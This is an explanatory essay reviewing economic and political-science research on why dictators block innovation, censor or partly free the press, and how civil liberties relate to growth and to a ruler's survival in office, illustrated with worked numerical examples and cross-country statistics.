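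Suppose an innovation raises output by 10%, but a ruler's advantage over his rivals is twice as large if he blocks it as if he adopts it. A ruler with no advantage has a 50% chance of staying in power if he adopts and a 40% chance if he blocks, so he adopts. A ruler with a moderate advantage has a 75% chance if he adopts and a 90% chance if he blocks. Even with the extra output, adopting is worth only 82.5 (1.1 × 75) to him, compared with 90 for blocking, so he blocks. A ruler with a very large advantage stays in power either way, so he adopts because he will be richer.

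The most and least secure rulers therefore accept change, and those in the middle resist it. This qualifies Kant's claim about the army, because a ruler who goes from weak to fairly strong may become less tolerant, and he stops worrying only once he is much more secure. Patience does not appear in the condition, just as it dropped out of the small model when the liberty raised growth.

Rulers have more reason to block change when they also have income that does not grow with technology, such as feudal rents from land. Acemoglu and Robinson's formula for this case implies, though they do not discuss it, that a more patient ruler accepts change sooner. His tax revenue will grow while his rents will not, so the rents matter less to him the further ahead he looks. Patience can therefore make a ruler more willing to accept change when the benefit keeps growing, even though it makes him less willing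 to allow a liberty that raises output only once.

A skilled population gains more from new technology, so the ruler benefits more from allowing it. But Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that rulers may hold back schooling because it may also help their opponents organize.

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to nineteenth-century Europe. Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855. Historians they cite say the government feared that railways would let workers move around and that education would create opponents of the monarchy. In Austria, Emperor Francis refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". British landowners did not resist industry, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this partly to the House of Lords, which protected the landowners' position.

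They call these readings speculative. It is hard to judge how secure a ruling class felt except by its actions, which are what the readings are meant to explain. A change within one country is somewhat better evidence. Prussia's landowners opposed industry in the early nineteenth century and became more favourable after the 1850s, when an alliance with industrialists secured their power. But Germany also faced rapidly industrializing neighbours at the time, and in the model that would matter for a separate reason.

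A backward country is easier to invade, so a foreign threat can make blocking innovation more dangerous than allowing it. Russia built railways and freed its serfs after losing the Crimean War. Japan began to industrialize rapidly after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The threat gave Japan's leaders a strong reason to want engineers, but apparently none to want an opposition. As the country industrialized, they adopted a constitution on the Prussian model that kept a small group in control, and they left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government.

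Even experts in the ruler's own service can endanger him. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorship, Egorov and Sonin (2026) describe a minister who must judge whether a plot against the ruler is serious. A capable minister can be fairly sure when a plot is strong enough to succeed, so he will join it for a modest bribe. A less capable minister worries that he has misjudged the plot and will be punished when it fails. If half of all plots are weak and the punishment is as bad as losing $1 million, a minister in their model who recognizes 90% of weak plots will join an apparently strong one for anything over $100,000, while one who recognizes only half of them wants more than $500,000. A ruler who fears plots may therefore prefer a less capable minister.

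Egorov and Sonin think this helps explain why Olson's stationary bandit is a poor model of modern dictators. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were among the most powerful dictators, and they led their countries into disaster. Three extreme cases are weak evidence against the theory, since a very powerful ruler may still feel insecure. But they do show how little a ruler's large stake in a country protects its subjects.

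### Subjects who decline to innovate

Besides obeying or rebelling, subjects can keep doing things the old way. Czeglédi (2010), in *Closing the gap by securing individual rights*, adds this choice to McGuire and Olson's model of the stationary bandit. In the extended model, an entrepreneur decides whether to introduce a new technology without knowing whether the government will respect constitutional limits or maximize its revenue.

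Czeglédi argues that innovation depends on secure rights more than imitation does. While an imitator follows a known recipe, an innovator has to try arrangements that may fail, sign contracts about things nobody has done before, and buy specialized equipment that a government can easily threaten to seize. The new technology therefore produces more when rights are secure, but insecure rights also reduce its output more.

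An example with invented numbers shows how this can stop her. Suppose that under a government that keeps to its constitution, she would earn 100 with the old technology and 110 with the new one. Under an unconstrained ruler, she would earn 60 with the old and 50 with the new. She then innovates only if she thinks the chance of facing an unconstrained ruler is below one half. Even if the ruler is as patient as Olson's argument requires and sincerely wants the innovation, she still hesitates, because he would protect her only for as long as it benefited him.

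According to Czeglédi, such a ruler needs either a limit that he cannot remove or a commitment to rights that he would not give up for extra income. Protecting civil rights can signal that he has one of these. A ruler who protects only factories may just be looking after his tax base, but if he also lets people speak and associate, he is accepting activities whose effects, like those of innovation, he cannot predict, so people can infer that something other than revenue restrains him.

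If this is right, free speech has economic value partly because the ruler's reasons for allowing it are not economic. A purely self-interested ruler would therefore find it difficult to obtain the benefit. He could tolerate critics as a constrained government does, but if people knew that he did it for the revenue, they would expect him to stop when the critics became too troublesome. To obtain the benefit, he would have to accept real limits on his power.

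Czeglédi tested part of the argument on countries' progress towards American income levels between 1970 and 2005. Poorer countries usually catch up faster. In the main analysis, this tendency was weaker where civil liberties were weaker, and it could not be distinguished from zero in countries with the worst score. But the same analysis also found a separate effect, in which weaker civil liberties were associated with faster catching up, with other factors held constant. The results were much weaker when a measure of democratic institutions replaced civil liberties. Czeglédi replies that formal institutions, unlike actual liberties, can be ignored. This is plausible, but the test does not show that liberties worked by signalling a constraint.

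### Rights as a signal to investors

The legal scholar Daniel Farber makes the best case that a patient ruler would protect rights in his own interest. *Rights as Signals* (2002) starts from the fact that rights burden governments by overriding what they would otherwise want to do. A government that entrenches rights gives up power now for later benefits. Investors can infer that it has a low discount rate and is less likely to seize their property. Courts that vigorously enforce human rights also demonstrate their independence, which investors value even if they don't care about human rights. More investment then leads indirectly to growth.

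The legal scholar Eric Posner had explained social norms in a similar way. In his theory, reviewed in *Signaling Discount Rates* (2001), people need to convince others that they value the future enough to give up the immediate gains from cheating.

A signal of this kind works only if an impatient ruler would not find it worth sending. Suppose a ruler who entrenches a right immediately gives up powers worth 100 million to him and gains 20 million a year in tax from new investment. If his discount rate and yearly risk add up to 10%, the new revenue is worth 200 million, so he grants the right. If they add up to 25%, it is worth only 80 million, and he refuses. When a government grants the right, investors can reasonably conclude that it is planning for the long term.

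Farber's argument addresses the main worry about the small model, in which patience made rulers less tolerant. Patience has a different effect in the two cases because of when the ruler's losses come. In the example just given, he loses at the start and gains for years afterward, which suits a patient ruler. In the small model, the liberty also puts his rule at risk every year, and a patient ruler has more to lose from that.

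Suppose a free press would raise output by 30% and add two percentage points to a ruler's yearly risk of losing power. The ruler with both rates at 5% would allow it because he needs a gain of only 20%, but the patient and secure ruler would refuse because he needs 67%. Investors who took a free press as a sign of patience would therefore be trusting the ruler with the shorter horizon. If the press multiplied the ruler's risk instead, the secure ruler would need only 13%, and investors could take his tolerance as a sign of security. But patience alone would still make a ruler less willing to allow a free press.

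So Farber's argument probably works best for rights such as a fair trial, which mainly prevent a ruler from jailing people or taking their property at will. It is weaker for the right to organize a party, since the main danger to the ruler is that the party will replace him.

The signal can also fail because a dishonest ruler copies it. A ruler who plans to seize the new factories would compare the 100 million he gives up with the value of the factories, not with the tax he might collect from them. If they are worth 300 million and he can take them soon, he has good reason to grant the right now and seize them later. Investors are safer if the right is hard to withdraw and the courts that enforce it can also protect their property from him, but then they are relying on the courts rather than his patience.

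Rulers may also find less risky ways to reassure investors than allowing free speech. OpenGlobalRights' *Are human rights treaties a "reputational umbrella" for foreign investment?* reports that in 135 developing countries between 1982 and 2011, human rights violations often deterred foreign investors, but ratifying human rights treaties apparently reduced this effect. A ruler can ratify a treaty without letting anyone criticize him. If ratification is enough to attract investment, his interest in investors gives his critics little protection.

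## Why some dictators allow a partly free press

Ratifying a treaty may reassure investors, but a ruler still needs reports to find out whether his governors are stealing from him, and he would like to be the only one who reads them. In 1921 Lenin demanded "full and truthful information", then divided it into unofficial information for the leaders of the Communist International and official information for everybody else. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2007) opens with his words and examines why a ruler finds it so hard to keep the two kinds of information separate.

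### The ruler's information problem

A ruler's own officials know the most about how his policies are going, but they also have the most reason to hide problems. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) examined internal communications between a Chinese monitoring agency and upper-level officials, and found that officials distorted what their superiors heard about citizens' online complaints.

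Suppressing news can do serious harm. Local authorities in China first heard of SARS, a new respiratory disease, in November 2002, but according to Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, there was no real action until the end of March 2003. Beijing hospitals hid patients or moved them elsewhere when World Health Organization officials visited. When the organization issued a global warning in mid-March, the Chinese Propaganda Department forbade the media to report it.

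Dictators can be just as badly informed about their own popularity. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceausescu called a mass meeting in Bucharest to show how much support he had, and the recording shows his surprise when the crowd turned on him. Egorov and Sonin also cite Hosni Mubarak, who seemed unaware of his unpopularity the day before he fell, and Vladimir Putin, who apparently relied on poor intelligence when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. All three had ruled for more than twenty years.

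A ruler can use a secret service to watch his officials, but the officials can bribe it, and he has to share power and money with it. Some dictators, including Trujillo in the Dominican Republic and Mobutu in Zaire, created several services that could spy on one another. Using several services makes bribery harder, but it is slow and expensive, and secrets leak.

Independent newspapers are much harder to bribe, because an official would have to pay all of them. But the ruler's opponents can read them too, and they learn both that a policy has failed and that everyone else knows it.

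### Judging officials through the press

Egorov and colleagues model this choice. A dictator receives oil revenue, which does not depend on his officials, and taxes the rest of the economy. The taxed economy produces more when officials provide public goods such as roads and contract enforcement. A project succeeds only if the dictator has chosen the right policy and the official in charge works hard. A competent dictator always chooses the right policy, but an inept one sometimes does not. The dictator sees total output but not what each official did, so he needs a report on each official to decide whom to reward.

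A dictator can use a secret service to monitor his officials, but an official who has failed can pay it to keep quiet, and preventing such deals costs the dictator money. Free media give him honest reports, but his subjects get them too. Without those reports, a poor man cannot tell whether the whole country is doing badly, because he knows only his own income, which depends partly on luck. When the media report a failure, all citizens learn of it at once and conclude that the dictator is inept, and each is willing to rebel because he expects the others to. Censorship reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since the truth may still get out, and is more likely to in more democratic countries.

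Oil revenue can lead a dictator to censor the press, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an inept dictator keeps 100 million a year in taxes if he allows a free press, but runs a 2% yearly risk that a reported failure brings him down. If he censors the press and relies on a secret service, he keeps 70 million and the risk falls to 0.5%. With a discount rate of 5%, his rule is worth about 1.43 billion with a free press and 1.27 billion with censorship, so he allows a free press. If he also receives 100 million a year in oil revenue under either policy, his rule is worth 2.86 billion with a free press and 3.09 billion with censorship, so he censors. He switches once oil brings in more than 40 million a year. The bad government that comes with censorship still costs him 30 million a year, but he can afford it, and he has more to lose if he falls.

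Egorov and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing countries with one another and following them over time. They measured media freedom with indices from Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders, oil reserves and production with figures from the oil company BP, and democracy with the Polity IV dataset. They also used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself in other years, so lasting differences in culture or geography cannot produce the result.

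They estimate that 10% more oil reserves lowers media freedom by 0.4 points, which is small on a hundred-point scale like Freedom House's. But the estimate uses the logarithm of reserves, so it implies a fall of about three points if reserves double and nearly ten if they grow tenfold. The effect is especially strong in less democratic countries and absent in mature democracies, where governments have other ways to find out what officials are doing. The version published in 2009 shows the same pattern, according to Egorov and Sonin's survey.

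An oil-rich ruler might instead use oil money to buy off people who would otherwise demand a free press. Egorov and colleagues therefore controlled for income per person, the size of government and inequality, and the link between oil and censorship held. They also found that freer media was associated with a better bureaucracy, which supports the part of the model about officials. The link between oil and censorship supports that part less strongly, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict the same link from fear of revolt, without any need to monitor officials. Soviet history does not separate the two explanations either. Mikhail Gorbachev introduced his policy of openness on a large scale in 1987, after the oil price fell sharply in 1986, but the Chernobyl disaster also happened in 1986.

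### Letting through a limited amount of bad news

A dictator in this model has to choose between a free press and a censored one, but most real censors have more options. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) shows why a government might let journalists expose local officials while adjusting how many exposures it allows. An early draft of that paper, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009), models a government that sets a maximum number of negative reports and blocks any beyond it.

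In the model, each district has an official who may be corrupt. A district is more likely to do badly if its official is corrupt, or if the national economy or the government's policies are poor. The only news the papers can report is that a particular district is doing badly, and the government punishes the official of any district they report on. People in failing districts want a revolution, but it is likely to succeed only if many districts join.

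This example, again with invented numbers, shows how a limit on reporting can prevent a revolt. A country has 100 districts, and the number failing in a given year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The chance that a revolt succeeds equals the share of districts that join it, and a failing district joins if it thinks that chance is above 75%. If the press reports everything, people rebel whenever more than 75 districts are failing, which is about one year in four.

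Now the government stops the reports at 41. Readers who see 41 reports know only that between 41 and 100 districts are failing. People in a failing district lean towards the higher numbers, because their own trouble suggests that trouble is widespread. Their average estimate is just under 75, so they stay at home, however bad things really are. With a limit of 42, the estimate would be just over 75, and they would rebel whenever the papers reached the limit, which would happen in more than half of all years. A government that sets the limit slightly too high is therefore much worse off than one that sets no limit.

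The government could also prevent revolt by banning all reporting, but then the press could not help it catch corrupt officials. With more reporting, it catches them more often, so it can deter them with milder punishments, which are easier to impose. Total press freedom is best for catching corrupt officials but allows some revolts, so a government with a lot to lose from a revolt prefers to limit reporting. It needs the press less if it has other ways to control its officials, such as party discipline or police investigations.

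Lorentzen stresses that the arrangement works only if journalists stick to local failures. A newspaper that could describe the state of the whole country would reveal what the limit on reporting is meant to hide. Chinese journalists call the corresponding rule "swat flies but don't beat tigers". Information that the government cannot control, such as information on the internet, creates a similar difficulty, and in an extension of the model it can lead the government to restrict newspapers more.

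Journalists can report every official failure in a good year, but in a bad year they reach the limit while many districts still have something to complain about. The press can help a villager whose official robs him only if his story comes out before then. By stopping the reports, the government also keeps itself from learning which other officials have failed.

### Silence and credibility

Readers know that their newspapers are censored, so they can draw conclusions from what is missing. In *State Censorship*, Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2015) prove that this gives a ruler a reason to let some bad news be published even when censoring it would have no other drawback.

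Suppose that news about a ruler can take any whole value from −3, a disaster, to +3, a triumph, and that all seven values are equally likely. The press discovers the news 80% of the time. If the ruler suppresses −3 and −2, a reader who sees no news cannot tell whether the press found nothing or the ruler censored it. The reader's average estimate of the missing news is −1.3. The ruler therefore allows a −1 to be published, because silence would make readers think worse of him. If the press discovers the news 95% of the time, silence is more likely to mean censorship, so the ruler allows −2 as well and suppresses only −3.

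When censorship has some drawback for the ruler, he would do even better if he could commit to censoring slightly less than he is tempted to, because people would then be less likely to suspect hidden bad news when the press is silent. Shadmehr and Bernhardt suggest that he could do this by handing censorship to someone with a smaller stake in his survival. Frederick II's underpaid censors may have unintentionally helped him in this way.

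How much a ruler gains from a strong press depends on how people already see him. If they expect to gain a great deal from a revolution, he prefers a press that uncovers almost everything to one that uncovers almost nothing, because only good news that people believe can save him. If they expect to gain little, he prefers the weak press. A popular ruler may therefore have the least use for a strong press, even though he could most easily survive criticism.

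Egorov and Sonin use a related model to explain why propaganda has to contain some truth. People in the model keep a ruler if they think he is at least as likely to be strong as weak. Suppose they initially think he has a 30% chance of being strong. Without any news they remove him, and with an honest press he survives 30% of the time. He does best with a press that always calls him strong when he is strong, and 43% of the time when he is weak. A favourable report is then right half the time, which is just enough for people to keep him, so he survives 60% of the time.

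The dictator's editors must admit his weakness in the remaining cases, or people will stop believing them. If he has more than a 43% chance of being able to overrule them in secret, even reports that favour him become worthless and he falls. He gains most by choosing editors for their bias and then leaving them alone. This gives newspapers some protection, though mainly those he has already filled with friendly staff.

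### Openness as a defence against coups

Dictators lose power more often to people close to them than to the public. Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. A well-informed public can make a coup riskier.

*Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2018) examines one way this can happen. It studies governments that publish economic data, not governments that free the press, and relies on earlier findings that such data make mass protest easier. A coup shows the public that the regime is divided, so it may set off an uprising in which the plotters lose their own positions. Suppose a coup triples the regime's chance of falling to the public. If that chance is 5% when the data are published, a general who removes the leader raises his risk of losing everything to 15%.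 If it is 1% when the data are secret, a coup raises his risk only to 3%.

The leader accepts some extra danger from the public to frighten his generals. In the small model of a ruler's tolerance, a liberty always raised his yearly risk of losing power. A partly free press may instead lower that risk, in which case he would allow it even if it did nothing for output.

In their data, leaders of more transparent autocracies were indeed less likely to lose power in a coup. Entrenched leaders and personalist dictators, whose regimes draw their legitimacy from the leader himself, were particularly unlikely to publish information. Both have less to fear from their own elites. This counts against the idea that a long and secure reign will make a ruler more open, because in this model he discloses most when he is new and his colleagues might still replace him.

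The public can also protect a ruler from insiders. In a model by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, which Egorov and Sonin summarize, openness may help mobilize citizens to defend the ruler, and insiders who expect this are less likely to move against him. He benefits only if enough people prefer him to whoever would replace him. If a journalist persuaded people to prefer a replacement, the ruler would lose this reason to tolerate her.

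### Persuasion in place of terror

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2018) argue that many recent dictators rely less on fear than Hitler, Stalin and Mao did, and more on appearing competent. In their theory, a small informed elite can see whether the ruler is competent, but the public has to judge from its living standards and what it hears. If the public decides he is incompetent, it overthrows him.

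*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2016) lists several ways a dictator can spend money to stay in power: propaganda, censorship, buying the elite's silence and equipping the police. All of them leave less money for living standards, which are evidence of his competence. Manipulation works best at middling levels of development. In very poor countries repression is cheaper, and in highly modern ones the informed elite is usually too large to silence.

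They support this with data on leaders of non-democracies who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 58% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. The fall in killings is even larger among dictators who did not face civil wars or major insurgencies. Better reporting of abuses should have made recent dictators look worse, so the decline is probably real.

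Poll data also fit the theory. In democracies, highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of the government, but in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical of it, and they know more about censorship. A ruler may therefore lose little by leaving a small critical newspaper alone if most of its readers already share its opinion of him.

Peru under Alberto Fujimori shows how little this kind of restraint can protect the press. Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed television stations to slant their coverage. When an aide proposed death threats against one television owner, Montesinos refused because he thought them clumsy. Instead, he took away the man's Peruvian citizenship, and the owner lost his station under the rules against foreign ownership of the media. Montesinos had reason to worry about television, since the regime collapsed soon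 after a single broadcast showed him paying a bribe.

A dictator who stops terrorizing people because it hurts his image can start again when he thinks it would be useful. Guriev and Treisman think this may have happened in Turkey, where the government detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt.

### What a long reign does to the news

Olson's argument explains why a ruler would want his country to prosper, but the ruler also has to know what is going wrong there. This need for information helps address Egorov and Sonin's objection that Olson's account does not fit modern dictators. They also cite research that found that longer tenures brought lower economic and social benefits, and that countries that kept the same leader for decades accounted for a disproportionate number of growth failures. They partly blame rulers' fear of capable ministers, which they think may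 also have contributed to the famines in Ukraine under Stalin and in China under Mao.

The figures on tenure do not by themselves refute Olson, because his argument depends on how long a ruler expects to stay, and a man who has ruled for thirty years may be too old to expect many more. The figures can also be reconciled with the finding of Clague and colleagues that property is safer under long-serving autocrats. A ruler may learn to leave his subjects' property alone and still govern badly, because nobody dares to tell him that his policies are failing. His stake in the country's output would then be as large as Olson supposed but would do his subjects much less good.

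China since Mao may be a partial exception. Egorov and Sonin cite one study in which the Communist Party kept capable officials by rotating them between jobs and promoting them, and another in which personal connections mattered a great deal at the top. If the party can judge its officials without newspapers, its government benefits but journalists have less protection.

Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, conclude that authoritarian institutions may help growth at some stages of development, but that their primary role is to keep the elite unaccountable. A partly free press fits this description. The ruler tolerates it for particular services, and he has reason to stop tolerating it when the oil price rises, when local failures become too common to print safely, or when he no longer fears his rivals. The services are also narrow. A report that a governor has stolen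 the road money helps a ruler decide whom to dismiss, but he has no reason in any of these models to allow an essay on whether anyone should rule as he does.

Even the useful kind of reporting can fade while the regime stays strong. According to Lingua Sinica (2026), a publication about Chinese media, journalists in China expose official misconduct much less often under Xi Jinping, who has stressed the party's control of the press. It describes one rare exception, a June 2026 article in *Southern Weekly* about a civil servant who drowned while fishing with a senior local official. A county investigation had found the death accidental. The newspaper used the dead man's messages and expense records to document systematic misconduct by his superiors, the leaders of one rural township.

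## Cross-country statistics on civil liberties, growth and survival in office

A ruler deciding whether to tolerate a critical newspaper would want to know how much it would raise his yearly risk of losing power and how much it would add to his country's output. The models have to assume these numbers, but researchers have tried to estimate them by comparing many countries over several decades.

In the small model of a ruler's tolerance, the ruler gains from allowing a liberty only if it raises output by more than d / (r + p), where d is the risk the liberty adds, r is his discount rate and p is the risk he already faces. The calculations below set r and p at 5% each, so a liberty must raise output by more than 10% for each percentage point of risk it adds.

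### What a free press costs a ruler in tenure

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs examined about 150 countries from 1970 to 1999. They report that press freedom and civil liberties, which they class as coordination goods, reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent. Other public goods either made no difference to survival or improved it. Fidel Castro and Kim Jong Il both kept coordination goods scarce. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs point out that Castro risked nothing politically by improving Cuba's health care, and that Kim risked little by raising North Korean literacy above 95 percent.

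Bueno de Mesquita and Downs do not say whether they mean percent or percentage points, but the difference hardly matters for a government that usually survives. At their lower figure, a 95% chance of survival falls to about 80% on either reading. With 15 points of added risk, output would have to rise by 150% before the ruler gained. Even a ruler so impatient or insecure that r and p add up to 30% would need a rise of 50%, which no newspaper could plausibly bring about.

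The estimate looks too high, though. A government with a 5% risk of losing power each year has about a 60% chance of lasting a decade, while one with a 20% risk has about an 11% chance. In the article that sets out their model of revolt, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that democratic leaders keep their jobs only about half as long as autocrats on average. Halving a ruler's expected time in office means roughly doubling his yearly risk, from 5% to 10%. If both figures were right, a free press would add 15 percentage points to an autocrat's yearly risk, three times as much as full democracy would. This is possible, because people who cannot vote a ruler out may use a free press to organize against him in the streets. But governments also loosen censorship when they are already in trouble. The Soviet Union under Gorbachev, for example, would push the estimate up even if openness had done nothing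 to bring the regime down.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, writing for general readers in *Foreign Affairs*, give no margin of error and do not say how large a change in press freedom they mean. The full analysis is probably in their 2006 working paper, *Strategic Coordination, Public Goods, and Political Survival*. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite that paper in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* for the idea of coordination goods.

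### Published figures and protest

Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2015), in *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability*, studied a much narrower kind of openness, the publication of economic data. Their index is based on whether governments in 125 countries reported each of 240 variables to the World Bank from 1980 to 2010. Countries with higher scores tend to have freer newspapers (the correlation with Freedom House's press score is 0.62), but a government can publish its inflation rate and still jail editors.

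Their reasoning resembles that of the models of the press. When official figures show a shrinking economy, each citizen learns that others have reason to be angry too and becomes more willing to join a protest.

Autocracies that were one standard deviation more transparent had a 40 to 50% higher risk of falling to a mass revolt or becoming democratic. The estimate is imprecise because only about 30 of the 137 regimes in the main analysis ended in either of these ways. If transparency were unrelated to these outcomes, a result this strong would still occur by chance 5 to 17% of the time, depending on the other factors the analysis controls for.

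Weak rulers might publish more data because people demand it, and then fall because they are weak. Hollyer and colleagues reply that weak rulers should be vulnerable to every kind of threat. They found more general strikes and demonstrations in more transparent autocracies, but no clear increase in assassinations or guerrilla wars, and their estimates suggest a lower risk of coups. This makes weakness a less likely explanation, though they describe their findings as associations and say that some bias remains. The counts of strikes and demonstrations come from the archives of the *New York Times*, whose reporters may hear about more of the protests in open countries. This affects the evidence on strikes more than the evidence on collapse, because the fall of a government is much harder to miss.

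If a ruler's whole 5% risk of losing office comes from revolt and democratization, a 45% increase from publishing the data would add 2.25 points, and he would need about 22% more output to compensate. If only two of the five points come from these threats and the rest from coups and other dangers, publishing would add 0.9 points, and he would need 9% more output. A lower risk of coups might offset some or all of the added risk.

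The small model leaves out the possibility that prosperity itself makes a ruler safer, but cross-country data provide estimates of this effect. Hollyer and colleagues' estimates imply that each extra percentage point of growth lowers the risk of collapse from below by about 3 to 5%. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found a similar effect, about 4%, for leaders who depend on a small coalition. At that rate, annual growth would have to be about nine points higher to cancel a 45% increase in risk. Even if a liberty helps the economy, the resulting contentment therefore offsets little of the danger that the liberty poses to the ruler.

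### From press freedom to protest to removal

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also estimated how press freedom affects protest. They measured protest with an index much like the one in their test of oil and aid, and press freedom with Freedom House's ratings of "not free", "partly free" or "free". Under leaders with the smallest coalitions, a one-step rise on this scale raised protest slightly more than a serious earthquake did. An earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

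The analysis includes earthquakes because a ruler cannot see them coming. He will usually act early against a threat he can foresee, so the protests that do break out are a poor measure of the danger he would face if he did nothing. An earthquake brings people together in shelters, strains the government's budget and shows how competent officials are.

In a separate analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in protest over three years raised a small-coalition leader's risk of removal by 20 to 30%. If the two results can be combined, which is a rough procedure, one step of press freedom raises his risk by about a twentieth, from 5% to 5.25%. He would then need only 2.5% more output. But this estimate counts only the danger from protest, and leaves out the officers and officials who might desert a ruler after reading about his failures. The link between protest and removal was also no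 longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for repression.

| What the ruler allows | Added yearly risk | Rise in output needed |
|---|---|---|
| A free press and civil liberties (about 150 countries) | 15 points | 150% |
| Full democracy, judged by leaders' average time in office | 5 points | 50% |
| One standard deviation more published economic data | 0.9 to 2.25 points | 9 to 22% |
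| One step of press freedom, through protest alone | 0.25 points | 2.5% |

The rows describe different liberties, so they needn't agree, but that alone can't explain a sixtyfold difference. The statistics are good evidence that openness endangers autocrats, but they give very little idea of how much. The lower estimates may also be too low for rulers who ban newspapers, who matter most here. Rulers are more likely to allow newspapers when they think them safe, so newspapers would probably be more dangerous to the rulers who ban them than to those who allow them.

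Studying a single country reduces this problem. Zakharov, in *Political Cycles of Media Repression*, used records of the harassment of journalists in Vladimir Putin's Russia. Local elections there take place at different times in different places, on dates set in advance, so sudden unrest cannot explain their timing. Repression rose around elections and eased between them, which gave the media time to regain credibility. Survey data showed that the repression was extremely effective at reducing the threat of protest. This is better evidence that censorship works than a comparison of Russia with Sweden, but it does not show how many more years censorship keeps a ruler in office.

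### Liberties over a ruler's career

The statistics on tenure count against Kant's expectation that a secure ruler would be more tolerant. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a small-coalition leader's risk of removal after five years is less than a sixth of what it was in the first month. Yet Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found in *Political Life Cycles* that freedoms and public goods shrink the longer a leader stays in power, and that private goods, such as opportunities for corruption, make up a growing share of the rewards he hands out.

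This fits the version of the small model in which a liberty adds a fixed amount to the ruler's risk, so he becomes less tolerant as he becomes more secure. But fear of critics cannot fully explain this, because other public goods declined too. An established leader may just have less need to please anyone outside his coalition.

### Growth without liberties

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs also found that countries can sustain significant growth while the government suppresses coordination goods, except at the highest levels of income per person. Regimes that did both were substantially more likely to survive. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a ruler who wants output will protect dissent.

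Economic growth under suppression does not show that suppression is harmless to the economy. A country that grew at 6% a year under censorship might have grown at 7% without it, and in that case the ruler lost the tax revenue on the difference.

Growth figures from autocracies may also be unreliable. Hollyer and colleagues acknowledge in a note that autocrats may inflate their figures in bad times, though not by enough for the World Bank's reviewers to reject them. If they do, suppression looks less damaging to growth than it is, and the error is probably largest where nobody dares to check the government's figures.

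The exception for the highest incomes is harder to interpret, because almost all of the richest countries are democracies. Perhaps a country cannot become very rich without civil liberties, or perhaps people demand liberties once they are rich and few autocrats survive the demand. The second explanation has serious support. Czeglédi cites several papers by the economists Erich Gundlach and Martin Paldam, who argue that income is the best predictor of democracy. Both explanations imply that rich autocracies will be rare, and with so few cases it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

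By Czeglédi's figures, South Korea's output per worker reached about 30% of the American level in 1985, when the country scored 5 on Freedom House's civil liberties scale, which runs from 1 for the freest countries to 7. Its score then improved to 2, and it went on catching up. Korea may have needed liberty to keep catching up, or it may have gained liberty because it had already come so far. Iran's output per worker was about 35% of the American level in 1980. Iran has scored between 5 and 7 since then and has fallen further behind, but it also had a revolution and a long war. Czeglédi presents such cases only as illustrations.

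Czeglédi's regressions, which support a link between liberties and economic catching up, address the exception more systematically. They cover 89 to 106 countries in five-year steps from 1970 to 2005. In the main analysis, liberties seemed to matter differently for countries above and below about 37% of American output per worker. The difference disappeared when Czeglédi compared each country only with itself over time, but most countries' liberty scores change too slowly for that comparison to show much. It is therefore plausible that a ruler can do without civil liberties until his country is nearly rich, but there is little evidence for it.

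### How much output a ruler gives up

Eberhardt, in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, estimates that democracy raises income per person by about 10% on average in the long run. Compared with the figures in the table, that gain would be enough for a ruler who believed the estimate based on protest alone, barely enough for one who believed the lowest estimate for published data, and far too little for one who believed either of the other two.

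The ruler would also have to wait for the gain, while his extra danger would begin at once. If the whole 10% arrived after ten years, a ruler whose discount rate and yearly risk add up to 10% would value it about as much as an immediate gain of 4%. But Eberhardt's figure is an average over countries that differ a great deal, and some rulers might gain much more. It also describes democracy as a whole. An autocrat who allowed free speech but refused elections might get less than 10%, though conceivably most of it. Research that separates the parts of democracy gives some support to the more hopeful view, since freedom of expression comes out among the main drivers of long-run growth.

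Studies that cover longer periods or different sets of rights also tend to find some benefit. Alfonso-Gil, Lacalle-Calderón and Sánchez-Mangas (2014), in *Civil liberty and economic growth in the world*, followed 149 countries from 1850 to 2010. After controlling for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them at once, they found that growth was faster after moves toward civil liberty. Their data on liberty came from Polity IV, which mainly scores the rules of political competition and the limits on those in power, so a country's score can improve without its newspapers becoming freer. Czeglédi's weaker results for democratic institutions also came from Polity IV, so the choice of index seems to matter a good deal.

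The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Human rights and economic growth* reports a causal effect of freedom and participation rights on growth. It uses a dynamic panel, a method that accounts for how a country was growing before its rights changed. This makes it less likely that the result reflects growth producing rights, but something else, such as a new generation of leaders, could still have produced both.

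### Which liberties go with growth

A ruler can grant some civil liberties and withhold others, so it matters which ones contribute to economic growth. Freedom House's civil liberties score combines four parts: freedom of expression and belief, rights of association and organization, the rule of law, and personal autonomy and individual rights. In *Civil Liberties and Economic Development*, BenYishay and Betancourt tested the parts separately and found that the last one explained long-term growth better than any available measure of property rights.

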